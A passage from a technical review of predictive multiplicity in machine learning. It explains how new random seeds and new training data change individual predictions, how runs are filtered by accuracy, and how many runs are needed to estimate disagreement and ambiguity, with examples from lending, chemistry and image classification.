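A similar split appeared among 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb, "does", is also the main-clause auxiliary, so a model can form the question correctly by a rule that moves either one. When the first auxiliary and the main-clause auxiliary were different verbs, some models moved the first and others moved the main-clause one.

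Both tasks are artificial, and the researchers chose test examples on which the rules were certain to conflict. Such examples may be rare in practice, so the experiments do not measure how often an ordinary user would get a different answer from a model from another training run. However, models that all meet a strict accuracy requirement can still disagree widely. A Rashomon set that required 99% accuracy on familiar strings would contain all 270 models, including pairs that gave opposite answers to almost every unfamiliar string.

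## How much disagreement comes from the data and how much from training

Retraining with a new random seed can reverse an applicant's prediction, and so can training on a new sample of past borrowers. A lender that wants more stable predictions needs to know which has the larger effect. It can study the effect of seeds by retraining on the records it already has, but this will miss most of the disagreement if the sample has the larger effect.

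### Splitting the variance for one applicant

Let f(x) be 1 if a model predicts repayment and 0 if it predicts default. Both the dataset D and the seed are random, and p(D) is the share of runs on D that predict repayment. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of the prediction in two:

Var[ f(x) ] = E_D[ p(D)(1 − p(D)) ] + Var_D[ p(D) ]

The training part is E_D[ p(D)(1 − p(D)) ], the variance between seeds on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The data part is Var_D[ p(D) ], which measures how much the share of positive predictions changes from one dataset to another.

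Suppose the lender was equally likely to collect any of four datasets:

| Dataset | p(D) | Variance between seeds | Squared distance of p(D) from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.145 | 0.065 |

The total variance is 0.21, of which training contributes 69% and the data 31%.

The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance. Two runs on the same dataset therefore disagree 29% of the time on average, and two runs on separately drawn datasets disagree 42% of the time. A researcher can estimate the split between data and training by measuring both rates.

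The lender has only one of the four datasets. With dataset 1, it would see no disagreement because every run would approve the applicant, but with dataset 3 the runs would split about evenly.

The total alone is not enough to determine the split. If p(D) were 0.7 on every dataset, the total would still be 0.21, but all of it would come from training. If the lender instead used a deterministic logistic regression that approved the applicant on 70% of datasets, all of the 0.21 would come from the data. Self-consistency, measured with a fresh dataset and a fresh seed for each run, would be 0.58 in every case.

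Estimating the data part also takes several seeds per dataset. Averaging only five runs per dataset leaves some variation between seeds in the averages. In the example, this would add a fifth of the training part to the estimate of the data part, raising it from 0.065 to about 0.094.

### Causes behind the two parts

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into three groups:

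- Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes. They weaken as the dataset grows.
- Structural causes belong to the problem itself, such as a loss with several low points or an important variable that nobody recorded. More data of the same kind does not remove them.
- Procedural causes are choices made in modelling, such as an optimiser that depends on its starting point, or a restricted model class.

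Statistical causes show up mainly in the data part. The training part usually needs both a structural cause and a procedural one, such as a loss with several low points and a random start that affects which of them a run reaches. Removing either cause removes the disagreement. Logistic regression removes the structural cause, and a fixed seed with fixed arithmetic removes the procedural one. Assigning each cause a percentage of the training part therefore makes little sense. Parikh also considers a clean attribution difficult, because it would require knowing what a perfect optimiser would have found.

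Causes can also influence one another. Parikh describes a chain of effects from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Noisy outcomes make a model's loss vary more between samples, which widens the gap between training and test performance. Developers respond by choosing simpler model classes, which tend to have larger Rashomon ratios. The variance split would miss this last effect because it treats the model class as a fixed part of T.

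Some structural causes of disagreement appear in neither part. Parikh connects the Rashomon effect to partial identification, an econometrics term for problems where the data can narrow an answer only to a range. Suppose half of a group of patients choose a treatment, and 60% of them recover, compared with 40% of the others. Nobody knows how the treated patients would have done without the treatment, or the others with it. Without further assumptions, the treatment's average effect on the recovery rate could be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points.

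Records of a million more patients would not narrow that range. But a procedure that subtracts one recovery rate from the other would return about 20 points for every large sample and every seed. The disagreement from training and the disagreement from the data would both be close to zero, even though many other answers fit the data equally well.

Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data is plausible for disagreement that comes from the data, at least when training settles on one answer as the sample grows. It is not true of a standard Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance. If many models have a true error rate within 1 percentage point of the best, a set with a tolerance of 0.01 will include them however much data the lender collects.

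### Fresh samples and fresh seeds in chemistry

Some evidence suggests that the data often contributes more to disagreement than training does. Parikh cites a 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues, who found that the way researchers split their data often added more variance to machine learning experiments than the seed did. That study was about benchmark performance, which can stay steady while individual predictions change.

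Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured the effect on individual predictions in nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. The tasks included predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain and whether a drug damages the liver.

For each dataset, ten small neural networks were trained, each on a new bootstrap sample, and all 45 pairs were compared on the same test cases. The two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

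These networks differed in both their data and their seeds. To see how much the seeds mattered, the researchers replaced each network with an average of five, all trained on the same bootstrap sample from different initial weights. Averaging five runs removes four-fifths of the variance between seeds and leaves the variance between bootstrap samples unchanged. On eight of the nine datasets, churn changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. On the ninth, which concerned the heat resistance of porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, it fell by 4.6 points, from about 21.8%.

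This result alone would not rule out a large effect from seeds. If a molecule's average score is exactly at the cutoff, two models will conflict half the time, however little their scores vary. But the researchers also averaged five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, and churn fell by 40% to 54% on every dataset. Averaging could therefore stabilise many of the predictions if the models were trained on different data.

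These figures give a rough estimate of the split between data and training. If the molecules' average scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, churn is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Let w be the share of the variance that comes from seeds. Averaging over five seeds leaves 1 − 0.8w of the variance, so it multiplies churn by √(1 − 0.8w). For the metal-organic frameworks, churn fell by 21%, so w is about 0.47. For the other eight datasets, w is below 0.2.

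Under the same assumption, averaging five networks trained on separate bootstrap samples should reduce churn by 55%. The observed reduction was slightly smaller, so the estimate is reasonable but not precise.

However, bootstrapping changes the data a lot, since two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original records. A lender that adds a month of new loans to several years of old ones changes its data far less, so seeds could account for a larger share of the churn in its predictions.

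The datasets were also small, but adding data may reduce churn only slowly. Prastalo and Jablonka varied the number of training molecules in BACE, a dataset about blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. Churn was 18.2% with 200 molecules, 14.9% with 800 (the lowest figure), and 16.1% with 968.

A measure of how far apart the networks' scores were fell by only about 13% with each doubling of the data. At that rate, halving it would take 32 times as many molecules. For a simple model with few parameters, standard theory predicts that it would halve with every doubling. These networks had more than half a million weights and fewer than a thousand training molecules, which may explain the difference.

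### Retraining and data updates

Watson-Daniels and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that predictions are slightly more sensitive to retraining than to data updates. They used the Adult census dataset, a credit card default dataset, and about 244,000 US mortgage applications (HMDA).

The researchers measured the effect of retraining by training five networks with different seeds and computing ambiguity. They measured the effect of an update by computing churn between an earlier network trained on part of the dataset and a later one trained on all of it. The partial dataset contained a random half of the records for the large update and 95% of them for the small one.

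The experiments used ordinary networks and "uncertainty-aware" ones, which have a Gaussian process as their final layer to make them less confident about cases unlike their training data.

The table gives their results for ambiguity and the large update, along with the range that the ambiguity implies for the average conflict between two of the five seeds.

| Dataset | Network | Ambiguity over five seeds | Conflict between two seeds | Churn, large update |
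|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ordinary | 0.047 | 0.019–0.028 | 0.058 |
| Credit | ordinary | 0.053 | 0.021–0.032 | 0.050 |
| HMDA | ordinary | 0.021 | 0.008–0.013 | 0.042 |
| Adult | uncertainty-aware | 0.12 | 0.048–0.072 | 0.074 |
| Credit | uncertainty-aware | 0.10 | 0.040–0.060 | 0.067 |
| HMDA | uncertainty-aware | 0.14 | 0.056–0.084 | 0.12 |

Even the published figures do not fully support the conclusion. For ordinary networks, the large update caused more change than retraining did on two of the three datasets, Adult and HMDA.

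The comparison is also uneven, because ambiguity counts any conflict among five models, while churn compares only two. When five models disagree about a case, they split 4–1 or 3–2. Four of the ten possible pairs conflict in a 4–1 split, and six in a 3–2 split. The average conflict between two seeds is therefore 40% to 60% of the ambiguity.

On this fairer comparison, the large update caused more change than a new seed in every row, although the margin for uncertainty-aware networks on Adult is too small to mean much. For ordinary networks, the small update caused churn of 0.028 on Adult, 0.029 on Credit and 0.007 on HMDA, close to the churn from a new seed.

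The update figures still do not correspond exactly to the data part of the variance. The large update doubles the amount of data, whereas the data part compares samples of the same size. The uncertainty-aware networks in the large-update test also ranked cases slightly less well than those in the retraining test (AUC 0.84 versus 0.87), so some of their churn may reflect worse models.

### Whether the same people are affected

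Watson-Daniels and colleagues also checked whether new seeds and new data change the predictions for the same people. With ordinary networks, the five seeds already disagreed on 73% to 85% of the cases that changed after the small update, and on 47% to 68% of those that changed after the large one. If the two kinds of instability were unrelated, the overlap would be only about 2% to 5%, the share of all cases on which the seeds disagreed.

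A lender with one dataset can find many of its unstable predictions by retraining with new seeds, but it would miss about a third to a half of those that a large update would change.

Which dataset is least stable depends on the type of network. HMDA had the lowest ambiguity with ordinary networks and the highest with uncertainty-aware ones. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that uncertainty-aware networks may put more predictions close enough to the cutoff for a small change to reverse them. The split between data and training therefore depends on the combination of dataset and training procedure, so a lender cannot assume that another lender's figures apply to its own models.

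The paper also gives a theoretical bound that appears to add the two effects together:

expected smooth churn ≤ β√(πn)/γ + 2ε

Here n is the number of training records, β is the most that replacing one record can change any score, and γ sets how gradually the loss changes near the cutoff. The term β√(πn)/γ accounts for the change of dataset, and 2ε accounts for the choice of a different good model from the Rashomon set for each dataset.

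However, the paper defines smooth churn as a difference in average loss, so the bound does not limit the number of conflicting predictions.

### Varying one random step at a time

Several random steps in training contribute to the disagreement, and Apicella and colleagues tried to separate their effects. They held the data fixed and varied only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. They did this for five datasets and four batch sizes, which gave 80 pools of 100 models.

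Three of the datasets were tables of numbers describing spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms. The researchers used networks with two hidden layers for these. The other two were Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, for which they used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. They tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

On the tabular data, the small sets produced by varying the initial weights often had the highest ambiguity, and the larger sets produced by varying the data order or dropout had less. This is good evidence that the initial weights cause more conflict in these networks, because adding models to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, and a small set with high ambiguity must contain models that differ a lot.

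When all three steps varied, the set's size and ambiguity were close to those from varying the initial weights alone. Apicella and colleagues conclude that initial weights are the main source of disagreement on tabular data.

The effects of the random steps differed much less on the image datasets. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, so admitting less accurate models added few new conflicts.

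The CIFAR-10 networks were about 86% accurate on average, so two typical networks from these pools could conflict on at most about 28% of images, even with an ambiguity of 50%.

Ambiguity also doesn't show how unevenly conflict is distributed across cases. Apicella and colleagues computed, for each test case, the share of model pairs that gave it different labels. On several datasets, most cases were stable and a small group accounted for much of the conflict. On the image datasets, the conflict was spread over a larger share of cases.

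### Agreement for different reasons

Two models can give an applicant the same label while relying on different inputs. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of models that gave a case the same label and measured how many of the most important inputs the two models shared. They identified those inputs with four attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

On tabular data, the overlap between models was generally lower when the initial weights varied than when only the data order or the dropout varied. The differences were again smaller for images.

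This complicates Parikh's suggestion that networks with different seeds often reason in similar ways, which may be true for some random steps and not others. Attribution methods can also give different results for the same model, so low overlap between two models' attributions is only indirect evidence that the models work differently.

### Limits of the comparison between random steps

Whenever Apicella and colleagues held a random step fixed, they set its seed to 0. All the models in a pool that varied only the data order therefore started from the same initial weights. Those weights may have been unusual, and data order might have mattered more or less with different ones.

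The accuracy figures suggest that the choice of initial weights had some effect. On the waveform data, pools that started from the seed-0 weights averaged 83.2% to 83.9% accuracy, compared with 84.0% to 84.5% for pools in which the initial weights varied. On the handwritten digits, the seed-0 weights were slightly better than average.

Apicella and colleagues describe models that differ only in data order or dropout as more accurate on average, but on the waveform data they are less accurate. The difference could come from one draw of the initial weights. Repeating the experiment with several fixed seeds and averaging the results would show how much the choice of seed matters.

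The researchers also used one type of network for tables and another for images. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether initial weights mattered less for images because of the data or because of the network. The learning rate was also 100 times lower for tables, which may have kept those networks closer to their initial weights and so made those weights matter more.

### Why the contributions do not add up

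The results for spoken letters do not fit the assumption that each random step has its own separate effect. At a batch size of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 1.2 when only the data order varied and 0.9 when only dropout varied. If the effects were separate, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with all three steps varying would be 2.2 points, but it was 1.5.

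The overlap was even greater in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, where a one-bit change produced nearly as much disagreement as varying every random step. Once a run has diverged, further randomness may add little disagreement.

The variances from varying each random step separately need not add up to the variance from varying them together. Suppose two random steps each amount to a coin toss, and the model approves an applicant only if the tosses match. With one toss fixed, varying the other gives approval half the time, a variance of 0.25. Varying both also gives approval half the time, so the variance is still 0.25. Adding the separate variances would give 0.5, twice the largest variance a yes-or-no prediction can have.

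The same overlap can occur between the data and the seed. Suppose one toss represents the dataset and the other the seed. On either dataset, half of the seeds lead to approval, so p(D) is always 0.5. The law of total variance then attributes all of the variance to training. But a researcher who held the seed fixed and varied the dataset would see the prediction change half the time, and could just as well attribute all of the variance to the data.

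The law's two parts add up exactly only because it counts any overlap between them as part of training. This makes the chemistry results more convincing evidence that the data can dominate, because averaging over seeds should have reduced both the overlap and the separate effect of the seeds, yet churn hardly changed on eight of the nine datasets.

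## Whether less accurate runs belong in the set

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from runs that went badly. A lender that got a bad run would probably notice the poor test score and train again. Many researchers therefore apply a performance filter, keeping only the runs that score above some threshold. Others keep every run, because they have to or because they doubt that they can identify the worse models from a test score.

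### The case for a filter

Some training procedures occasionally fail. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned a large version of the language model BERT 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Test accuracy differed by more than 15 percentage points between some runs.

Failed runs can make predictions look less stable than they are. Suppose 10% of a lender's runs fail and refuse everyone, while the other 90% all approve one applicant. Disagreement μ for that applicant is 0.36 if the failed runs count and zero if they don't. The effect on ambiguity is worse, because a single failed run is enough for every applicant approved by a good run to count as ambiguous.

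Less extreme errors also leave room for runs to disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that two independent runs disagree on about as many cases as one run gets wrong. This holds if the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among cases that 70% of runs put in a class, about 70% belong to it. In the paper's experiments with eye scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On blood cells, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. These experiments compare two network designs, so they are only indirect evidence about more and less accurate runs of the same design.

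If the lender really would discard a failed run, the filter is part of its training procedure T, and the models that pass it are the ones the lender might deploy.

### When a developer cannot discard a run

A developer who adds noise for privacy may not be able to select models by accuracy, because doing so breaks their original privacy guarantee, as Kulynych and colleagues point out.

As an extreme example, suppose a procedure ignores its data and tosses a coin to return model A or model B. The result reveals nothing about anyone. The developer then adds a rule that a model must classify at least 80 of the 100 training records correctly. Model A gets exactly 80 right, including Alice's. If the dataset had instead contained someone else's record that A misclassifies, A would have scored 79 and failed. Releasing model A now reveals which of the two records was in the data.

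Testing the models on public records is safer but can still weaken the privacy guarantee. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the probability of each acceptable model is its original probability divided by the probability of passing. One training record can affect both probabilities, so the privacy parameter ε can double, leaving aside the small allowance δ. If ε was originally 0.5, one record could make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, instead of 1.65 times.

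Kulynych and colleagues say that selecting models privately would require a special mechanism. Without one, the developer has to deploy whatever the run returns, so the set should include the inaccurate runs too. This argument is convincing for private training, but it doesn't apply to a lender that trains without a privacy guarantee.

### Models from an equally justified process

George and colleagues object that a threshold on one dataset can exclude a model that the same procedure would return on another. This is a good reason not to judge models by their loss on one training set, but it is a weaker objection to a filter that tests every run on the same held-out cases. It also does little to justify keeping a run that fails badly, since a developer who trusts an unstable procedure presumably expects to catch its failures. However, the held-out cases are also only one sample, so a filter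 may reject a run only because of which cases were chosen.

### Chance in the test score

Suppose two models are equally good in the long run, but on 10% of cases one is right and the other wrong. For a random test case, the first model's score minus the second's is +1 with probability 0.05, −1 with probability 0.05, and otherwise zero. This difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1. Over 10,000 independent test cases, the gap in accuracy has a standard deviation of:

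√(0.1 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points

Apicella and colleagues used tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Their two image datasets have 10,000 test images each, so the smallest tolerances are narrower than a typical gap between two such models. Their waveform dataset has only 1,000 test cases, for which the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1 point. With a tolerance of 0.1 points on that dataset, a run can make only one more error than the best run. Apicella and colleagues base their conclusions on trends across all the tolerances, so the smallest ones matter less.

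### Jordan's study of lucky seeds

Jordan tested whether the differences between runs are mostly due to chance of this kind. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

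Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs were really better, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second.

The study also estimated how much the runs differed in true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test images came. If a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance of its test accuracy is:

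(1/n²) × the sum over all n test images of e(1 − e)

Here e is the share of runs that get an image wrong. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. The small excess implies that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The same estimate for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.034 points.

With two classes and calibrated runs that have the same true accuracy, the expected variance of their test accuracies is the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. If a lender's models are wrong 20% of the time and it tests them on 1,000 cases, their test accuracies will have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point even if every run is equally good.

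A narrow filter would then remove runs almost at random. This should hardly affect the disagreement μ on new cases, but it could lower ambiguity, because a smaller set contains fewer models that might conflict.

### When runs really do differ

Jordan found that this result does not hold for every kind of training. The table gives standard deviations between runs, in percentage points.

| Training | Test accuracy | True accuracy (estimated) |
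|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The networks' accuracy also differed on test cases unlike the training data. The ImageNet networks had nearly equal true accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the standard deviation of their accuracy on sketches was 0.257 points.

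Later studies have found more exceptions. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Evaluation noise explained only 16% of the variance in final test success between seeds for one type of network and 37% for another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. Independent errors could not produce more than the sampling variance, so these runs probably differed in quality. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied image generators and found that the luckiest run of the largest model needed half as many training steps as the unluckiest to reach the same quality score.

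Runs with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how robust they can be proved to be. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. For each of 100 images, they tried to prove that no alteration below a certain size could change the network's prediction. At one size, they succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. Networks that did well on half of the images nearly always did well on the other half, so the choice of images alone does not explain the differences. The correlation was much weaker for photographs of the surface of Mars.

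An accuracy filter would not detect such differences. Ganesh and colleagues' definition allows several performance measures, each with its own threshold, so a developer who cares about robustness could include it among them.

### Setting the tolerance by a statistical test

Lockfisch and colleagues criticise fixed tolerances such as 1% as ad hoc. They trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical task and network design, varying only the initial weights of the last layer. They kept every run whose 95% confidence interval for error rate overlapped the best run's interval. Only two of the 1,000 runs failed this test, although accuracy on breast ultrasound images differed by up to 16 percentage points.

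Failing to detect a difference does not show that two models are equally good. The test set had only 156 ultrasound images. For one network design, the best run was wrong on 9.6% of them, and a run could be wrong on over 21% and still pass. A rule like this is most lenient towards developers with the smallest test sets.

Comparing confidence intervals also wastes information, because it ignores the fact that all the runs are tested on the same cases. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which exactly one of two models is right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, model A is wrong on 100 and model B on 120, so their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose also that A alone is right on 30 cases and B alone on 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would be as likely as getting at least 30 heads or at least 30 tails in 40 coin tosses, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

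Lockfisch and colleagues also applied this stricter test. For one network design on abdominal CT scans, only 12.2% of the other runs were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test set. This figure is probably too low, because the best of 50 runs is likely to have had a lucky score. The first run they trained is a fairer reference, and 67.3% of the other runs were indistinguishable from it. About a third therefore differed detectably from the first run, when chance alone would typically give about 5%. These networks trained for only five epochs, which may be why they differed more than Jordan's fully trained ones.

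Another approach is to widen the tolerance to allow for chance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives a formula for the extra allowance that keeps a truly good model in the set with a chosen probability. For error rates measured against a fixed reference model on 10,000 cases, a 95% probability requires an extra 2.4 percentage points. This is much more than the 0.32 points calculated above, because the formula does not assume that the two models usually agree. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) adds a similar allowance to an absolute threshold to recover the set that unlimited data would give.

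A wider tolerance also admits more bad models. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) therefore constructs two sets. At a given confidence level, the inner set contains only good models, and the outer set contains every good model. The data are insufficient to classify models that are in the outer set but not the inner one. The paper develops this method for families of statistical models, so applying it to neural networks would take further work.

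### Measuring from the best run or from a fixed level

A filter can compare each run with the best one or with a fixed level of performance. Coupkova and Boutin call a set with a fixed level "anchored".

A threshold measured from the best run tends to tighten as a developer makes more runs, as in the earlier example with an eleventh run. The table shows how large this effect can be with a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points below the best run. The runs have equal true accuracy, and their test accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's experiment.

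| Runs made | Typical best score, compared with the average | Threshold, compared with the average | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.23 | −0.07 | about 70% |
| 100 | +0.38 | +0.08 | about 30% |
| 1,000 | +0.49 | +0.19 | about 10% |

With 1,000 runs, the filter rejects about nine out of ten models even though all of them are equally good. A fixed threshold 0.07 points below the average would let about 68% pass, no matter how many runs the developer made.

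The standard Rashomon set does not have this problem, because the lowest loss in the whole class does not depend on how many models anyone trains. The disadvantage of a fixed level is that someone has to choose it. If it is too strict, all the runs may fail, and a developer who has already seen the scores could choose a level that excludes inconvenient models. Another option is to set the threshold relative to a chosen reference model, as in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. If the lender picks that model before making the other runs, more runs will not tighten the threshold, though the reference model's score still depends partly on luck.

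### Separating the filter from the measurement

Apicella and colleagues used the same test cases to filter the runs and to measure ambiguity. Runs that pass the filter tend to have made fewer errors on those particular cases, so they may also agree more on them than on new ones.

Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, avoid this in a study of forecasting. They keep only the models whose validation error is within 5% of the best, then measure disagreement on later test data. The remaining models still disagreed. In one example, 75 of 173 predicted that the price of Bitcoin would rise over the following week, and the other 98 predicted a fall. Albini and colleagues suggest adding a statistical method to account for uncertainty about each model's performance.

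A lender could use the same separation to find out whether its filter removes worse models or just ones that scored badly by chance. Suppose it makes 100 runs and ranks them on one set of 1,000 cases, then compares the top and bottom halves on another 1,000. If all the runs are equally good and the standard deviation between them is 1 percentage point, the two halves should differ on the second set by only about 0.2 points. A much larger gap in favour of the top half would mean that the runs differ in quality and a filter is justified. If there is no such gap, the lender has little reason to exclude anything but obvious failures.

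## What to measure over the runs and how many runs it takes

After deciding which runs count, a lender can summarise their predictions with a worst-case measure or a frequency measure. Worst-case measures, such as ambiguity, discrepancy and Hsu and du Pin Calmon's Rashomon Capacity, depend on the most extreme models in the set, however rarely training produces them. Frequency measures, such as disagreement μ(x) and self-consistency, depend on how often training produces each prediction. Extra runs make a frequency measure more precise but tend to make a worst-case measure larger.

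### Why ambiguity grows with the number of runs

If a share p of runs approve an applicant, m independent runs contain a conflict unless they all approve or all refuse. The probability of a conflict is therefore:

1 − p^m − (1 − p)^m

Suppose 1% of runs refuse an applicant whom the rest approve. The chance of a conflict is about 10% with 10 runs, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. This chance approaches 100% as the lender adds runs, but μ stays at 0.04.

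The same thing happens to ambiguity over a whole population. Suppose every run agrees on 90% of applicants, 1% of runs dissent on another 8%, and the runs split evenly on the remaining 2%. The lender can then expect these results:

| Runs | Expected ambiguity | Average μ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.023 |
| 20 | 3.5% | 0.023 |
| 100 | 7.1% | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.023 |

The training procedure is the same in every row, so ambiguity figures from pools of different sizes are not comparable. For instance, Watson-Daniels and colleagues computed ambiguity over five networks, and Apicella and colleagues over as many as 100. Nor can pools of different sizes be compared on discrepancy or on the viable prediction range, the gap between the highest and lowest scores that models in the set give a case.

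A researcher with a large pool can at least convert its ambiguity to a smaller pool size. If B₀ of m runs predict default for a case and B₁ predict repayment, the chance that k runs picked at random from the pool include a conflict is:

1 − [ C(B₀, k) + C(B₁, k) ] / C(m, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 100 runs predicts differently from the rest on a case, a random sample of five runs includes it 5% of the time. Averaging this probability over all cases gives the expected ambiguity for five runs, which the researcher can compare with another study's five-run result.

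### Which measure suits which claim

Worst-case measures are right for claims that a certain kind of model exists, because one equally accurate model that approves the loan is enough to support such a claim, however rarely training produces it.

The lender needs to know how often runs result in a refusal to measure an applicant's exposure to chance. An applicant refused in 1% of runs and one refused in 50% both count as ambiguous in a large enough pool of runs, but the second is 50 times as likely to lose the loan because of the seed.

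The distinction also affects how researchers judge a method for finding good models. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) argues that any estimate from a finite pool is too low, so the method that gives the highest figure is best. This is correct for ambiguity, which cannot fall when a set gains models, but not for disagreement, which the paper treats the same way. If a set contains only two models and they conflict over an applicant, μ is 1. Adding eight models that agree with the first lowers μ to 0.36. A method that gives a higher μ than retraining may simply be finding unusual models too often.

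### Estimating disagreement from a finite number of runs

The obvious way to estimate μ is to put the observed share of positive predictions, p̂, into the formula 4p(1 − p). On average this gives too low a figure, because p̂ comes from the same few runs whose variation it is meant to measure. Kulynych and colleagues correct for this with the standard adjustment for a sample variance:

μ̂(x) = 4 × m/(m − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

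This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many pools equals the true μ. It equals twice the share of pairs of runs that conflict, so a single estimate can exceed 1. If five runs split three to two, for example, μ̂ is 1.2.

Two runs are enough for an unbiased estimate of the average μ over a test set. To get it, the lender doubles the share of cases on which the two runs conflict. Estimating μ for one applicant takes many more runs, because two runs can only give an estimate of 0 or 2.

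### How many runs one applicant needs

Kulynych and colleagues prove a limit on the error of μ̂. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result which implies that p̂ differs from p by η or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2η²m). To be right with probability 1 − ρ, the lender sets this equal to ρ and solves for η:

η = √( ln(2/ρ) / 2m )

The error in μ̂ is then at most:

1/(m − 1) + 4 × m/(m − 1) × η(1 + η)

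With 5,000 runs and 95% confidence, η is about 0.019 and the error in μ̂ is at most 0.08.

A lender usually wants estimates for many applicants, and the same runs can serve all of them. For k applicants, the chance that at least one estimate of p is off by η or more is at most k times the chance for one. The lender can compensate by replacing 2/ρ with 2k/ρ. Since this number appears only inside a logarithm, the bound grows slowly:

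| Runs | Largest error, one case | Largest error, 10,000 cases at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | no useful limit |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The last column covers all cases at once, so the lender can look at the estimates, pick the applicants with the highest μ̂, and still rely on the bound for them.

However, reducing the error for one case to 0.05 takes about 12,100 runs, compared with about 3,100 for an error of 0.10. With 50 runs, the guarantee is almost empty, because the error bound is so wide that it excludes few of the values between 0 and 1 that μ can take.

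The bound is pessimistic, as Kulynych and colleagues found when they compared it with the actual error for one case. It has to hold for every p, and it assumes that p̂ is at its most variable and μ at its most sensitive to p at the same time. But p̂ varies most when p is near 0.5, where μ barely changes with p, and it varies little when p is near 0 or 1, where μ changes quickly.

Taking both into account, the standard deviation of μ̂ is approximately:

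4 × |1 − 2p| × √( p(1 − p) / m )

The typical error is largest when μ is 0.5, where it equals 1/√m, so it is at most about 0.14 with 50 runs and 0.014 with 5,000. Kulynych and colleagues trained 50 networks per privacy level on CIFAR-10. That is too few to measure disagreement precisely on any one image, but enough to give a rough idea of average disagreement and of which images are clearly unstable.

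Agreement within a small pool is also weak evidence that other runs would make the same prediction. If all 50 runs approve an applicant, up to about 6% of all possible runs could still refuse, at 95% confidence. With 100 unanimous runs, the figure is about 3%.

When a lender trains with differential privacy, the estimates depend on the private records. Kulynych and colleagues warn that publishing these estimates, or even showing them to the staff who make decisions, can reveal information about those records. They leave open whether anyone can compute μ privately and still get a useful answer.

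### A check on pools of 100

Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools to test whether 100 runs were enough for their study. The share of runs that passed the performance threshold had a median standard deviation of 0.097 with 10 models, 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. For a quarter of the settings, the standard deviation was still at least 0.066 with 100 models.

Sampling theory predicts that ten times as many models should reduce the standard deviation of any share by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which is close to the observed factor of 3.0. The check therefore shows how precisely 100 runs measure the share that pass, and that precision is adequate for comparing sets that differ greatly in size.

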